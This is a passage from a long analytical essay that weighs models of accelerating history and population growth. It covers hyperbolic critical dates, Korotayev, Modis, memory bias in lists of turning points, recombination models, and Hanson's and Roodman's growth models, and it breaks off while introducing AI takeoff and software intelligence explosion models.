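The slowdown can be dated in several ways without fitting a curve. The population's growth rate peaked around 1970, its yearly increase peaked around 1990, and the population itself should peak in about 2084. The first and last peaks are more than a century apart, somewhat more than Kapitza's 90 years.

Part of this width comes from adding countries together. Kapitza puts the transition in developing countries about 50 years behind that in developed ones. If every country changed quickly but at a different time, the world total would still change slowly. So a family in one country may go through a faster transition than the global curve suggests, but the curve alone can't show how fast.

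In *Models of the World human population growth*, Golosovsky (2009) asks whether the demographic transition is a crossover or a phase transition. In a crossover, one kind of behaviour gradually gives way to another. In a phase transition, the system changes its state, as water does when it freezes, and many of its properties change together. The transition's duration can't show which it is, because a phase transition in a small system also looks gradual. Physicists would test whether the change became sharper in larger samples, but there is only one world population.

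Earlier breaks in the record offer a rough substitute. Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, finds three stretches of hyperbolic growth, separated by a transition of about 1,000 years (500 BC to AD 500) and another of about 200 years (AD 1200 to 1400). After each transition, population returned to hyperbolic growth on a new path. The early figures are uncertain, but if he is right, Johansen and Sornette drew a single curve across two breaks. Nielsen dates the present transition from 1950 and says the path it leads to is unknown.

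## The critical date as the start of a slowdown

Nielsen leaves open where the present transition leads, but Korotayev thinks the general direction is already visible. He agrees that the old growth law must fail around the critical date, but expects a long slowdown afterwards, with turning points further and further apart. On this view, people alive today are living through the fastest period of change there will ever be.

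### Korotayev's argument

Korotayev's formula for the Modis–Kurzweil list, taken literally, implies about one turning point a year by the end of 2026 and ten a year by late 2028. He sees no grounds for expecting this. His main evidence is world population, which followed a hyperbola of the same form with almost the same critical date. Population left that hyperbola in the early 1970s and has since looked more and more like the upper half of an S-shaped curve. He puts the inflection point, where acceleration gave way to slowing, at 1973 for both population and world output.

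The fitted date of 2027 was therefore a rough guide to when the acceleration would end, and it was about fifty years late. Korotayev extends this result to turning points in general. He writes that their slowdown has also begun, a few decades before the dates he calculated from the two lists.

This last step is the weakest, because it generalises from one case. Korotayev supports it with a list of works on slowing innovation and growth, including a 2012 paper in which the economist Robert Gordon asked whether American growth was over. The newest items on the list date from 2020, so they can't show whether AI has changed anything since.

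He also has a theoretical reason to link population with turning points, since more people means more inventors. In the human part of Panov's list, the rate of turning points rises almost exactly in proportion to population. But this link doesn't explain a slowdown that began in the 1970s. Dividing Korotayev's curve for Panov's list by his curve for population gives about 0.0088 turning points a year for every billion people. At the 1950 population of 2.6 billion, that is one every 44 years, close to the 41 years on Panov's list. At today's 8.3 billion it is one every 14 years, and at the 10.3 billion that the UN expects in 2084 it is one every 11. By this rule, the rate of turning points would no longer head towards infinity, but it would keep rising slowly until the 2080s.

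Korotayev calls the years around the critical date the "singularity zone". According to *Global Society as Singularity and Point*, he holds that no real process ever reaches a singularity and uses the phrase as a metaphor for a phase transition into a new state. Zubkov uses a similar phrase for a time of worsening crises, but Korotayev's zone doesn't require a crisis. Korotayev's phrase doesn't specify how wide the zone is, and for population, the inflection point and the fitted date alone are more than half a century apart.

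### Why the first half of an S-curve is misleading

The standard S-shaped curve, the logistic, has the formula

N = K/(1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, t₀ is the date at which N reaches half of it, and a is the growth rate at the start. The curve is the solution of

dN/dt = aN(1 − N/K)

The first part, aN, would on its own give exponential growth. The bracket is the share of capacity still unused, so it starts close to 1 and falls to zero at the ceiling. The yearly increase is largest at the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling.

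The next table compares an S-curve that has a ceiling of 100 with an exponential curve. The two start out together, doubling every 20 years.

| Years from the midpoint | S-curve | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| −60 | 11 | 12.5 |
| −40 | 20 | 25 |
| −20 | 33 | 50 |
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| +40 | 80 | 400 |

Sixty years before the midpoint, the exponential is only an eighth higher than the S-curve. Historical estimates are often less accurate than that, so they could not distinguish the two curves. Early data also contain almost no information about the ceiling, K, because N/K is then so small that K hardly affects growth.

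A plain S-curve can't describe the whole history of population, though. Its percentage growth rate falls from the beginning, while that of world population rose for centuries. Korotayev therefore needs a hyperbola that turns into an S-curve, and the simplest way to get one is to add the same bracket to the hyperbolic law:

dN/dt = N²(1 − N/K)/C

The bend comes before the critical date because the population has a ceiling. With C at about 200 billion, von Foerster's hyperbola reaches 10 billion people 20 years before its singularity. If the ceiling is near 10 billion, the real population has to leave the curve well before that point. If the ceiling is 50 billion, the population could follow the curve until the last few years. The gap between the bend and the critical date depends on the ceiling, which the hyperbola does not determine.

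The equation also suggests that a ceiling isn't the whole explanation. Its percentage growth rate peaks when the population is half the ceiling. For a ceiling of 10 billion, that is 5 billion people, a level the hyperbola reaches in 1987. The real growth rate peaked in the 1960s, when there were fewer than 4 billion people. People began having smaller families well before the equation predicts.

### Modis's forecasts

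The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis, whose list Kurzweil borrowed, drew the opposite conclusion from it. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (2002), he argued that the pace of change had already peaked around 1990.

He defined the importance of a milestone as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next one. He then assumed that all the milestones on his list were equally important, which gives

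ΔC = I/ΔT

where ΔC is the added complexity, I is a constant and ΔT is the interval to the next milestone. Apart from the constant, his "complexity" is therefore Korotayev's macrodevelopment rate under another name. A reader who doubts that complexity can be measured this way can still treat the results as a forecast of intervals.

Modis fitted two curves to these values, plotting them against milestone number instead of year, which avoids the trouble with plain S-curves. In the first fit, complexity per milestone grows by a factor of about 2.1 each time. The intervals shrink by the same factor, as in Panov's formula, so this curve, although exponential in milestone number, also ends in a finite-time singularity. In the second fit, total complexity follows an S-curve, and the complexity added per milestone follows a bell curve.

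He preferred the S-curve partly on common sense, since the exponential would have put milestones only five days apart by about 2025. That is a good reason to reject endless acceleration, but a pace that levels off and stays high would also avoid such short gaps, and he didn't test that possibility.

His other reason was that the S-curve fit the data better, with a confidence level of 70 percent against 30 percent for the exponential. These figures measure how often chance alone would produce misses this large if the curve were correct, so 30 percent isn't low enough to rule the exponential out. The two curves also differ noticeably only over the last few milestones. Modis had only one entry for each twentieth-century milestone, and he assigned their margins of error arbitrarily. When he applied the method to another writer's list of 13 events, the peak came out at 1860. He called this exceptionally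 good agreement with 1990, though he conceded that it must be partly luck.

The table gives his forecasts, counted from the last milestone on the 2002 list, the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome, which he dates to 1995. (The 2002 paper counts from 2000, so its dates for the S-curve are five years later.)

| Milestone after 1995 | Exponential, 2002 | S-curve, 2002 | S-curve, revised 2025 |
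|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2008 | 2033 | 2023 (AI) |
| Second | 2015 | 2078 | 2050–2052 |
| Third | 2018 | 2147 | 2085–2092 |
| Fourth | 2019 | 2271 | 2142–2163 |

In a 2020 update of the paper, Modis noted that none of the exponential's first three milestones had appeared. He suggested that the one due around 2033 might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counts the emergence of AI in 2023 as that milestone, ten years early.

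The S-curve has done better than the exponential. It implied an interval of 38 years, the exponential implied 13, and the actual interval was 28 if we accept his choice of event. Someone else might have picked the smartphone as the milestone for 2008, but even a generous count would not produce the endless series of milestones that the exponential required by about 2020.

The slowdown has not appeared in his data. The last three intervals on his 2025 list are 55, 44 and 28 years, so the most recent is the shortest. The revised curve puts the next milestone 27 to 29 years after AI, which is about the same as the last interval. Nobody could observe a longer interval on this list before 2051.

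The peak has also moved. In 2002 Modis found it by interpolating between milestones, and the same calculation with his 2025 fit gives about 2015. Both times the peak lay roughly ten years before publication. As with Johansen and Sornette's critical date, this steady distance from the present probably reflects the method more than history. His latest wording is also more cautious. The 2002 paper placed the peak in the past, while Modis (2026), in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, writes that novelty "may soon begin slowing".

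### Curves within curves, and what follows the bend

In the 2002 paper, Modis also finds seven smaller S-curves inside the large one. Each is a period in which the pace of change rises steeply and then levels off. The last, which he calls "scientific", rises mostly between about 1460 and 1900 and has its midpoint at the steam engine. He argues that change in the twentieth century was fast but no longer accelerated much.

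In *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity*, David LePoire of Argonne National Laboratory describes a similar pattern in physics. He finds that discoveries in each field follow an S-curve, and so does the whole series of fields. Mechanics and gravitation developed slowly in the time of Galileo and Newton. Relativity, quantum mechanics and nuclear physics developed fastest, in the early and middle twentieth century. Fundamental discoveries have since become harder and more expensive.

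Nested curves make a slowdown easy to find but hard to interpret, because it could be the top of a small curve or the middle of the large one. On Modis's list, the pace levelled off and then rose again six times before the present, and one of those plateaus lasted almost 800 million years. An observer during any of them could have made a similar case that the pace had peaked.

A logistic curve is also symmetrical, but the symmetry comes from the formula, and we can't tell from data on the first half whether the second half will match it. Some who use the curve still project the future as a mirror image of the past. Modis concludes that the universe is about halfway through its life and has roughly another 15 billion years left. In a passage that Korotayev quotes, LePoire notes that only half of the discoveries on such a curve have been made by the inflection point. He counts three major phases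 so far, for life, humans and technological civilisation, so he suggests that three more may follow.

LePoire is more useful on what a slowdown would be like. He lists four directions the trend could take: utopia, chaos, slowing down and collapse. His title refers to early nuclear experiments in which physicists brought pieces of a bomb core as close to a runaway reaction as they dared, twice with fatal results. He suggests that society may be doing something similar by letting change speed up without knowing how much change it can absorb.

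He argues that much of the strain of modern life comes from the speed of change rather than from technology itself. Skills become obsolete, products reach millions of people before anyone has tested them at that scale, and firms avoid long-term investments because they can't tell which technology will last. After an inflection point, progress could continue with less of this strain. He compares this slowdown to annealing, in which a metal cools slowly enough for its atoms to settle and many of its defects to disappear.

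Some systems become simpler after a period of rapid growth. A forest recovering from a fire grows more complex until it runs short of a resource such as water, then becomes simpler without dying. Programmers rewrite software that has become too tangled to maintain, and the new version may be both simpler and more powerful. These examples show that a gentle slowdown is possible, but not that it is likely for a whole civilisation. LePoire also cites the anthropologist Joseph Tainter's argument that societies collapse when added complexity takes more resources than it brings in.

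LePoire imagines two alternative histories to explore what sets the timing of the bend. In the first, coal and oil never formed. The early Industrial Revolution still happens, because wood fuelled most of the first steam engines, but growth runs short of energy in the late nineteenth century and computers arrive much later, if at all. In the second, cheap nuclear power replaces fossil fuels after the Second World War, and the acceleration might continue for one more step. The bend comes later in this second history if energy is the limit, but at about the same time, in a cleaner and less stressed world, if the limit is how quickly institutions can adapt. LePoire admits that no experiment can decide between these two explanations.

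### The link that broke

In his 2019 essay *1960: The Year the Singularity Was Cancelled*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives another explanation for the bend, one that doesn't require a ceiling or a shortage. He starts from the loop in Michael Kremer's model, also used by Johansen and Sornette, in which better technology feeds more people and more people produce more ideas. He argues that the loop broke around 1960 because greater wealth no longer led to more children.

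A simple version of the model takes two equations:

(dA/dt)/A = gN

N = kA

A is the level of technology, N is population, and g and k are constants. In the first equation, the percentage growth rate of technology is proportional to population. According to Korotayev, Kremer reasons that inventing something costs the same however many people use it, and that a larger population contains more potential inventors. In the second equation, population rises with the food supply. Together they give dN/dt = gN², the equation for von Foerster's hyperbola.

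The second equation failed. If population instead stays constant, the first equation makes technology grow exponentially at the fixed rate gN, with no critical date. If population later shrinks, technology still advances, but more slowly each year.

This explanation fits the timing better than a ceiling does, since population growth could slow as soon as people wanted smaller families, however much room was left. It also separates two claims that Korotayev combines. The broken link explains why acceleration towards infinity ended in the 1960s or 1970s, but not why technological progress itself would slow while the number of people, and so of possible inventors, is still rising.

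Modis instead suggests that complexity depends on how fast the population grows rather than on its size, because he finds that the yearly increase in population peaked about 25 years before complexity did, roughly the time a newborn needs to grow up and contribute. A dependence on growth would bring the slowdown forward to the present. But the long-run record fits population size better. On a hyperbola, a tenfold larger population has a hundredfold larger yearly increase, while the pace of turning points in Korotayev's fits rose only tenfold.

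### Putting machines in the loop

The main objection to the slowdown view, which Alexander raises himself, is that AI could restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers. Societies used to turn wealth into researchers by feeding more children. If AI systems can do research, societies can build more computers instead, and falling birth rates no longer matter. In the equations, N becomes people plus machines, and the number of machines rises with output as population once did. The squared term returns, as in Solomonoff's model, and so does a critical date, which means the slowdown would only have delayed the singularity.

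Korotayev's equations do not include machine researchers. In an interview with IQ.HSE, a site run by his university, he said that global acceleration is over. But in their work together, he and the Grinins expect a powerful new acceleration of technology after the 2030s, followed by a slowdown in the late twenty-first and early twenty-second centuries. The critical date in their own list of technological transitions falls in the early twenty-second century, and IQ.HSE gives the year as 2106. A burst of progress driven by AI could fit this version, though it puts the start of the technological slowdown a century later than 1973, which largely undermines the claim that the slowdown has already begun.

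Korotayev and LePoire mention ageing populations and growing complexity as reasons change may slow. Ageing is a serious obstacle to research done by people, but much less of one if machines do the work. Complexity is a stronger reason, because problems can become harder for machines as well as people.

LePoire asks whether general AI will take over our social decisions and leave us in a technological utopia, and replies only that "the trend does not seem to be going that way". His stronger argument is that past a certain speed of change, society can't absorb new technology, and the result is chaos instead of progress. This limit would also apply to inventions made by machines, as long as people have to put them to use, but it would not stop the machines from improving one another.

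Modis places AI on his curve as one more milestone, comparable to the Internet. But he assumes that every milestone is equally important, so his method can't show whether AI, unlike the others, changes how quickly later milestones arrive. Only the date of the next milestone can show that. His revised forecast puts it around 2050, and an equally important milestone in the 2030s would mean that the pace was still rising.

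## Does the record single out a date at all?

Modis, Panov and Korotayev disagree about what follows the acceleration of history, but all three use lists of turning points to show that acceleration. The lists were compiled around 2000, and people know recent events much better than distant ones. Memorable events could therefore cluster near the present on such a list even if history had always moved at the same pace.

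### How memory can produce a hyperbola

The objection takes its name from the Weber–Fechner law, a nineteenth-century finding that the smallest change we notice is proportional to what is already there. Someone holding one kilogram may notice an extra 50 grams, while someone holding ten kilograms needs about 500. In the same way, a decade that has just ended seems long, while a decade in the Bronze Age seems negligible.

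In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber suggests that both individuals and history books may give equal space to periods that double in length going back in time. The period from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as the period from four to eight.

Suppose that a history book has three turning points for every such stretch. It will have three between 100 and 200 years ago, or one every 33 years, and three between 1,000 and 2,000 years ago, or one every 333. The frequency of turning points falls in proportion to their distance from the author:

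y = c/(t₀ − t)

Here c is a constant and t₀ is the year in which the author is writing. This is Korotayev's formula with t₀ in place of the critical date.

If memory explains the lists, the fitted date should fall close to the year of compilation. Panov presented his list in November 2003, and his fit gave 2004. Korotayev's dates for the two lists, 2027 and 2029, are more than twenty years after the lists were compiled, which counts somewhat against the memory explanation. But historians also hesitate to call a recent event a turning point, so the lists have fewer entries near the end, which lengthens the last interval and makes Korotayev's dates later.

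People in earlier centuries could have found the same pattern. Schmidhuber imagines a historian in 1525 who looks back on Western printing in about 1444, the European discovery of America 48 years later and the Reformation another 24 years after that. If the intervals keep halving, the dates converge on about 1540. In *Global Society as Singularity and Point of Transition to the New Phase*, Dobrolyubov reports that Korotayev once fitted a hyperbola to the events of antiquity as a joke and got a singularity in AD 115.

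Schmidhuber also offers a list in which the time left before 2040 halves at each step, from 512 lifetimes of 80 years down to a quarter of one. He gives each date an error of not much more than 10 percent, and he warns readers that he was born in 1963 and would like to see the convergence. Almost any regular scale would match entries as broad as the one at eight lifetimes. That entry should fall in 1400, give or take about 64 years, but it combines the Mongol Empire at its largest, in the thirteenth century, with the Reformation, which began in 1517.

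### Korotayev's reply

In *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev (2020) accepts that the Weber–Fechner effect can produce a hyperbolic series but concludes that the pattern on the two lists comes mainly from a real acceleration. In *Fresh Look at the Global History*, a review of the book containing this reply, Harper (2020) finds that the book clearly shows the hyperbolic pattern is real.

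The best support for the reply comes from a comparison with world population, which does not depend on which events people remember. For the human part of Panov's list, Korotayev finds a correlation of 0.997 between the rate of turning points and world population, where 1 would be a perfect match. For a list of purely technological transitions that he drew up with the Grinins, the correlation is 0.992.

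These correlations are less informative than they look, because any two quantities that rise steeply at roughly the same time will correlate strongly. If memory alone had shaped Panov's list, the rate of turning points would be inversely proportional to the distance from 2003. At the dates of his eight transitions from the Upper Palaeolithic to 1950, that rate has a correlation of 0.996 with the simplified version of von Foerster's population curve. A list shaped only by fading memory would have passed the test almost as well as the real one. The technological list doesn't help much either, since someone had to choose its entries too.

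Population itself is better evidence of acceleration than its correlation with the lists. There were probably no more than 5 to 10 million people before farming, and about 200 million at the time of Christ. That is about five doublings in ten thousand years, or one every two thousand years. The population doubled in the 40 years from 1960 to 2000. An error of a factor of two in the pre-farming figure would add or remove only one doubling, so no plausible error in the early estimates could eliminate the acceleration.

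The exact shape of the population curve is less certain. Valentin Kononov, in *Мистика и истина гиперболического закона* (The Mystique and Truth of the Hyperbolic Law), finds that the classic results rest almost entirely on estimates for 1650 to 1970. In other periods, population followed different laws, and growth alternated with stagnation.

The Novosibirsk philosopher Oleg Trubitsyn (2023), in *Критика обоснования ускорения истории* (a critique of arguments for the acceleration of history), notes that scholars calculated most of the early figures, which may be why the graphs look so neat. He applies this to Kapitza's claim that 9 or 10 billion people lived in each of his historical periods. Nobody can say whether 9 billion people lived in a period several thousand years ago, rather than 6 or 12 billion, and Kapitza also chose where each period began and ended.

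Trubitsyn finds a further problem in Kapitza's explanation, which treats humanity as one system whose growth depends on the number of possible links between people. Before the sixteenth century, most societies had little or no contact with those on other continents. Yet the formula fitted population growth while societies were isolated, and stopped fitting it in the age of globalisation, when they became connected as the explanation assumes. This removes a reason to expect the old curve to hold right up to its critical date, though it doesn't change the population figures.

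Korotayev's reply is therefore a good defence of the general claim that human history sped up, but a much weaker defence of the claim that turning points followed a hyperbola towards a particular year. A better test would use lists of turning points written in 1700, 1800 and 1900. If memory produces the pattern, each list should point to a date near when it was written, whereas a real singularity should appear at about the same date on all of them.

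### Do the entries belong on one list?

Dobrolyubov raises another objection, which would hold even if historians remembered the past perfectly. A mathematical singularity requires a quantity that means the same thing throughout the record, such as the number of people or the number of transistors on a chip. The lists combine the Cambrian explosion, the first primates, the first cities, electricity and the digital revolution. Since each counts as one transition, the formula gives the Internet the same weight as the invention of farming.

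He also objects that the recent entries are mostly European, and that we can't yet tell which of them will last. Rome had a large market economy and advanced engineering, but much of this disappeared when it collapsed, and historians now summarise the whole period in an entry or two. If Western civilisation collapsed as well, future historians might compress the printing press, steam power and computers in the same way, and the acceleration on their lists would be much weaker.

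Dobrolyubov accepts that technology is speeding up. He wants to measure how society itself changes, so for each size of political unit, he counts the first time people in a unit of that size came to share an identity and form a single society.

| Transition | Type of society | Dobrolyubov's date | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Settlement | 10,000 BC | Late Natufian villages in the Middle East |
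| 2 | Chiefdom | 8000 BC | Jericho |
| 3 | Complex chiefdom | 5000 BC | Eridu in Mesopotamia |
| 4 | City-state | 3000 BC | Egypt before its political centralisation |
| 5 | Territorial state | 1500 BC | The New Kingdom of Egypt |
| 6 | Nation | 27 BC | Italy under the first Roman emperor |

These dates show no steady acceleration. The intervals are 2,000, 3,000, 2,000, 1,500 and about 1,470 years, and Dobrolyubov fits a straight line to them:

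T(n) = −11,214 + 1,893n

where n is the number of the transition and T is its year, with negative numbers for years BC. Each step takes 1,893 years. The seventh transition, to a society that unites a whole civilisation, falls in 2037, and he thinks that Europe may be approaching it. The eighth, to a single global society, falls in AD 3930. This is his singularity, because a society with no outsiders could no longer develop through competition with its neighbours.

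The year 3930 is at least as fragile as the dates that he criticises. He gives an error of 125 years for the 2037 date, but his own six dates fall about 170 to 680 years from his fitted line. His fit gives some dates more weight than others, and weighting them equally moves the global transition to about AD 4590. He also suggests that modern European nations could replace Roman Italy as the first nations, and says this would have little effect on the pace. Dating those nations to 1800 does lengthen each step by only about 13 percent, but it moves the global transition to about AD 6070.

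The straight line also depends on where the record starts. Dobrolyubov dates the first human bands to 40,000 BC but leaves them out of the fit because he thinks society evolved by a different mechanism before farming. With that entry included, the first interval would be 30,000 years, and the series would speed up in some parts and slow down in others. He also allows that Western civilisation might complete the global transition itself, which would then take only another 250 to 500 years.

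His count is still useful as a counterexample. He started from much the same history as Panov but asked a different question about it, and got a date nearly two thousand years later than Panov's.

### Innovation as recombination

*Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) examines the mathematics instead of the events. It starts from the biologist Stuart Kauffman's idea of the "adjacent possible", which is everything one step away from what already exists. People or natural processes combine old things into new ones, which can then be used in further combinations.

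If there are M elements, the number of possible combinations of i elements is written C(M, i). Bellina and colleagues assume that larger combinations are harder to achieve, so only a share αⁱ of them succeeds, where α is a number between 0 and 1. (This α is unrelated to the shrinking factor in Panov's formula.) Adding up combinations of every size gives

αC(M, 1) + α²C(M, 2) + … = (1 + α)^M − 1

Each additional element therefore multiplies the number of successful combinations by about 1 + α. Growth in the model can be extremely fast because an element can combine with all the others at once.

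Suppose, in the simplest case, that every combination produces a new element, including an element on its own. One element produces one more, which makes 2. Those two have three combinations, which brings the total to 5. The next step gives 36, and the one after that nearly 69 billion. Growth is explosive, but the total is still finite after any number of steps, so there is no critical date.

The continuous version has a singularity. Each new element joins the process as soon as it appears, instead of waiting for the next step. If the pace of innovation rises by a factor of 1 + α with every new element, the waiting time shrinks by the same factor. The waiting times then add up to a finite total, as in Panov's formula, so infinitely many innovations fit into that time. Bellina and colleagues derive from this the hyperbola that Korotayev fitted to the two lists.

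They conclude that the singularity comes from treating a process that moves in steps as if it were continuous. The next table shows the effect for population, starting with 3 billion people in 1960 and applying the hyperbolic growth law from the 1960 forecast, first continuously and then in steps. In the step versions, people born during a step don't add to growth until the next one.

| Year | Continuous (billions) | One-year steps (billions) | 25-year steps (billions) |
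|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 1985 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 4.1 |
| 2010 | 12 | 11 | 6.2 |
| 2035 | none | more than a billion billion | 11 |

With one-year steps, the population is about 70 billion at the critical date and exceeds a quadrillion by 2034. It no longer becomes infinite, but the explosion is delayed by only a few years. With steps of 25 years, about one human generation, the delay is much longer, and the population doesn't pass 100 billion until 2085. The timing of the explosion therefore depends on how long new people, ideas or machines take to contribute to further growth, which a fit to the critical date doesn't measure.

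### A forecast that passes its own singularity

The continuous fit by Bellina and colleagues has a singularity in about 2058. Their step-by-step model puts the next two milestones on the Modis–Kurzweil list in 2045 and 2065, and they take the second date as proof that forecasts can continue past the singularity.

The forecast doesn't show this, because its steps differ in length. Each step lasts until the next milestone, and at each milestone the pace rises by about half, so each interval is about two-thirds as long as the one before: 45, 30, 20, 13, 9 years and so on. These intervals add up to about 133 years. Since the series starts in 1970, it has its own critical date in about 2103. The step-by-step model has no singularity only if its steps cannot keep getting shorter.

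Bellina and colleagues also date Modis's milestones 20 years too late. They count the ages back from 2020, but Modis counted them from 2000. This puts the entry for the transistor and the structure of DNA in 1970 instead of around 1950. Moving the whole list back by 20 years changes the fitted singularity from 2058 to 2038, much closer to Korotayev's 2029.

The next table sets their results beside earlier ones.

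| Data | Earlier critical date | Bellina and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Modis–Kurzweil list | 2029 | 2058 ± 18 (2038 with the list's own dates) |
| Panov's list | 2027 | 2016 ± 3 |
| World population | 2027 | 2084 ± 1 |
| World output | 2005, for output per person | 2048 ± 0.4 |

In the model for the two bottom rows, output grows as the square of population, so both should become infinite in the same year. The fitted dates are 36 years apart, yet each has a margin of error of less than a year. Those margins measure only how closely the data follow the chosen curve, and they leave out the main uncertainty, which is whether the curve is right.

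The population fit covers the years from 1000 to 2020 and passes exactly through the population of 2020, so it includes five decades in which growth had already slowed. Like the date that Johansen and Sornette kept having to move, the date it gives is about 60 years after the last data point. The fitted formula predicts an increase of about 120 million people a year, which is 60 percent more than the real figure of about 75 million, though Bellina and colleagues describe the two as in line with each other.

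They warn that the fitted date can change a great deal with the last observation, citing von Foerster's remark about earlier rulers as an example. In their version, Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity 300 years after his time, and Napoleon one only 30 years after his. But the 1960 paper gave these numbers as margins of error around its own doomsday date, as evidence that forecasts had become steadily more accurate. The warning is still right, as their own results and those of Johansen and Sornette show.

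Bellina and colleagues also challenge Korotayev's view that population and turning points followed the same law. Their population model involves only pairs of people, and the number of people follows a hyperbola. Their model of turning points involves combinations of every size, and the rate of new ones follows a hyperbola. Similar curves can therefore come from different processes. Korotayev could still be right that the two are linked because more people produce more inventions, but he needs separate evidence for the link.

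The last example, US patents, shows recombination without a singularity. Each patent combines technologies that have official codes. The number of codes grew roughly linearly up to 1980, and the number of patents grew exponentially from about 1900. The number of patents didn't head toward infinity at a finite date, because patents don't automatically become new codes. Recombination leads to a critical date only when its products quickly become ingredients for the next round.

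### Growth in jumps

If the record doesn't require a hyperbola, other curves might also describe it. Harper reports that Snooks, whose work helped start the search for a pattern, argues that the long-run trend is exponential, which would rule out a critical date.

The economist Robin Hanson, who challenged Vinge on the limits of prediction, took a middle position in *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He divided two million years of economic history into periods of hunting, farming and industry. Output grows exponentially within each period, and the growth rate jumps between periods. According to the Foresight Institute's *singularity part 2*, the rate rose about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry.

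| Mode | Approximate doubling time | Increase in growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 225,000 years | none |
| Farming | 900 years | 250-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 60-fold |
| Possible next mode | 3 weeks to 3 months | 60- to 250-fold |

The last row applies the two earlier jumps to an economy that doubles every 15 years. Over the long run, a series of jumps like this looks much like a hyperbola, because in both cases growth is faster when the economy is larger. But on a hyperbola, growth would have sped up steadily throughout the farming era, while in Hanson's model it stayed about the same for thousands of years and then jumped. Estimates of ancient output are too rough to show which is right.

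Hanson also estimates how long a transition would last, which most of the fitted curves don't. The transitions to farming and industry each took less time than the economy had needed to double in the old mode. If the next transition follows this pattern, it will take less than about 15 years. The pattern is barely informative for farming, since almost any change would take less than the old doubling time of 225,000 years. It is more informative for industry. If the industrial transition took 200 years, it lasted less than a quarter of the old doubling time, and the same fraction of 15 years is under four years.

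Two jumps are very few to base a forecast on, and the second was more gradual than the first. Hanson argues that this is because farming replaced hunting, whereas industry at first worked alongside farming. In his model, output grew a few hundredfold in each mode. At the present pace that takes a little over a century, so the Foresight Institute expects that the next jump might come this century. But the model doesn't explain what would cause it. If the jumps continued indefinitely, the modes would become ever shorter. Eight doublings at three months each take only two years, so even this model would soon reach a singularity unless the pattern stopped.

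### Growth with chance in it

The curves so far are deterministic, which means that a given starting point leads to exactly one future. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy added chance to the growth law. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate of output = sY^B + random shock

Y is world output, and s and B are constants. When B is positive, a larger economy tends to grow faster, as it does in the hyperbolic law. The random shocks stand for wars, plagues, inventions and everything else the formula leaves out.

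The shocks accumulate, because a lucky decade makes the economy larger and so raises its later growth rate, while a bad one delays later growth. The model therefore produces many possible histories from the same data, each with its own date of explosion. Most of the spread in dates comes from the economy's next few doublings, since the first alone takes about half of the time left before the explosion.

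Roodman fitted the model to estimates of world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. Half of the simulated futures exploded by 2047, and the chance that growth would never explode was close to zero. This near-certainty applies only within the model. Once the fit makes B positive, the formula includes no lasting limit, such as a shortage of resources or a fall in birth rates, that could prevent an explosion.

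Roodman's model also fitted some of the past poorly. Growth was faster during the Industrial Revolution than the model predicted, and slower in recent decades. Random shocks should not favour one direction for generations, so these long runs suggest another cause, such as a change of growth mode of the kind Hanson describes or the end of the link between wealth and family size.

Roodman took his result as a sign that the world economy is less stable over the long run than the steady growth of the last century suggests. He did not believe that output would become infinite, and he pointed out that explosive growth could end in collapse if it used up natural resources. For the early part of the record, estimates of output are little more than estimates of population multiplied by a subsistence income, so his result is not independent of the population curve that stopped fitting the data half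 a century ago.

### What can still be claimed

The acceleration itself is well supported for the last ten thousand years, because we can see it in population figures as well as in lists of events. For the four billion years before that, the evidence depends much more on which turning points someone chose.

Growth that follows Panov's law, Roodman's or an endless version of Hanson's would reach a singularity, so if any of them is right, the acceleration must have a limit. Population growth has already reached that limit. If economic or technological growth is only exponential, however, this argument doesn't apply, and any limit has to come from physical resources or people's choices.

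The record doesn't single out a date. For the same few sets of data, the critical date ranges from 2004 to beyond 2080, depending on the method and the last data point, and Dobrolyubov's social count moves it by millennia. Many of the fits still land in this century because, at each transition, the time left until the critical date is a small multiple of the interval that follows, and the latest intervals on any modern list last a few decades. The fitted date will therefore nearly always fall within a century of the author's own time, whether the acceleration is real or an effect of how people remember the past.

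The duration of the transition is the least certain of all. A curve that ends at a single point gives no duration, and the methods that do give one range from Hanson's few years, to 90 years for Kapitza's demographic transition, to the 250 to 500 years that Dobrolyubov allows for a global society. These figures differ because each author is describing a different process. The duration depends on how fast that process can work, and a list of past dates cannot measure the speed of a process that has only just begun.

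## Would AI make the change abrupt or drawn out?

People can measure the speed of AI research as it happens. AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. If they come to do all of it, progress could keep accelerating until years of change happen in months, or it could jump once and then settle at a new pace. Measurements published in autumn 2026 led several prominent forecasters to consider continued acceleration more likely, though the evidence is still mixed.

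### Fast and slow takeoff

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or centuries. In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would mean growth several times faster than today's, which takes more than twenty years to double world output.

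Bostrom's definition concerns what AI can do, while Christiano's concerns what the economy produces. If AI went far beyond human level in six months but firms took ten years to put it to use, AI's abilities would change abruptly and the economy would change gradually. Forecasters disagree partly because they use different definitions.

### When research speeds itself up

If AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of computer chips, Good's feedback loop would run through better software alone. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, calls the runaway version of this a "software intelligence explosion". In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that whether one happens depends mainly on r, the number of times software doubles when the total amount of research doubles.

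In simplified form,

S = E^r

dE/dt = S

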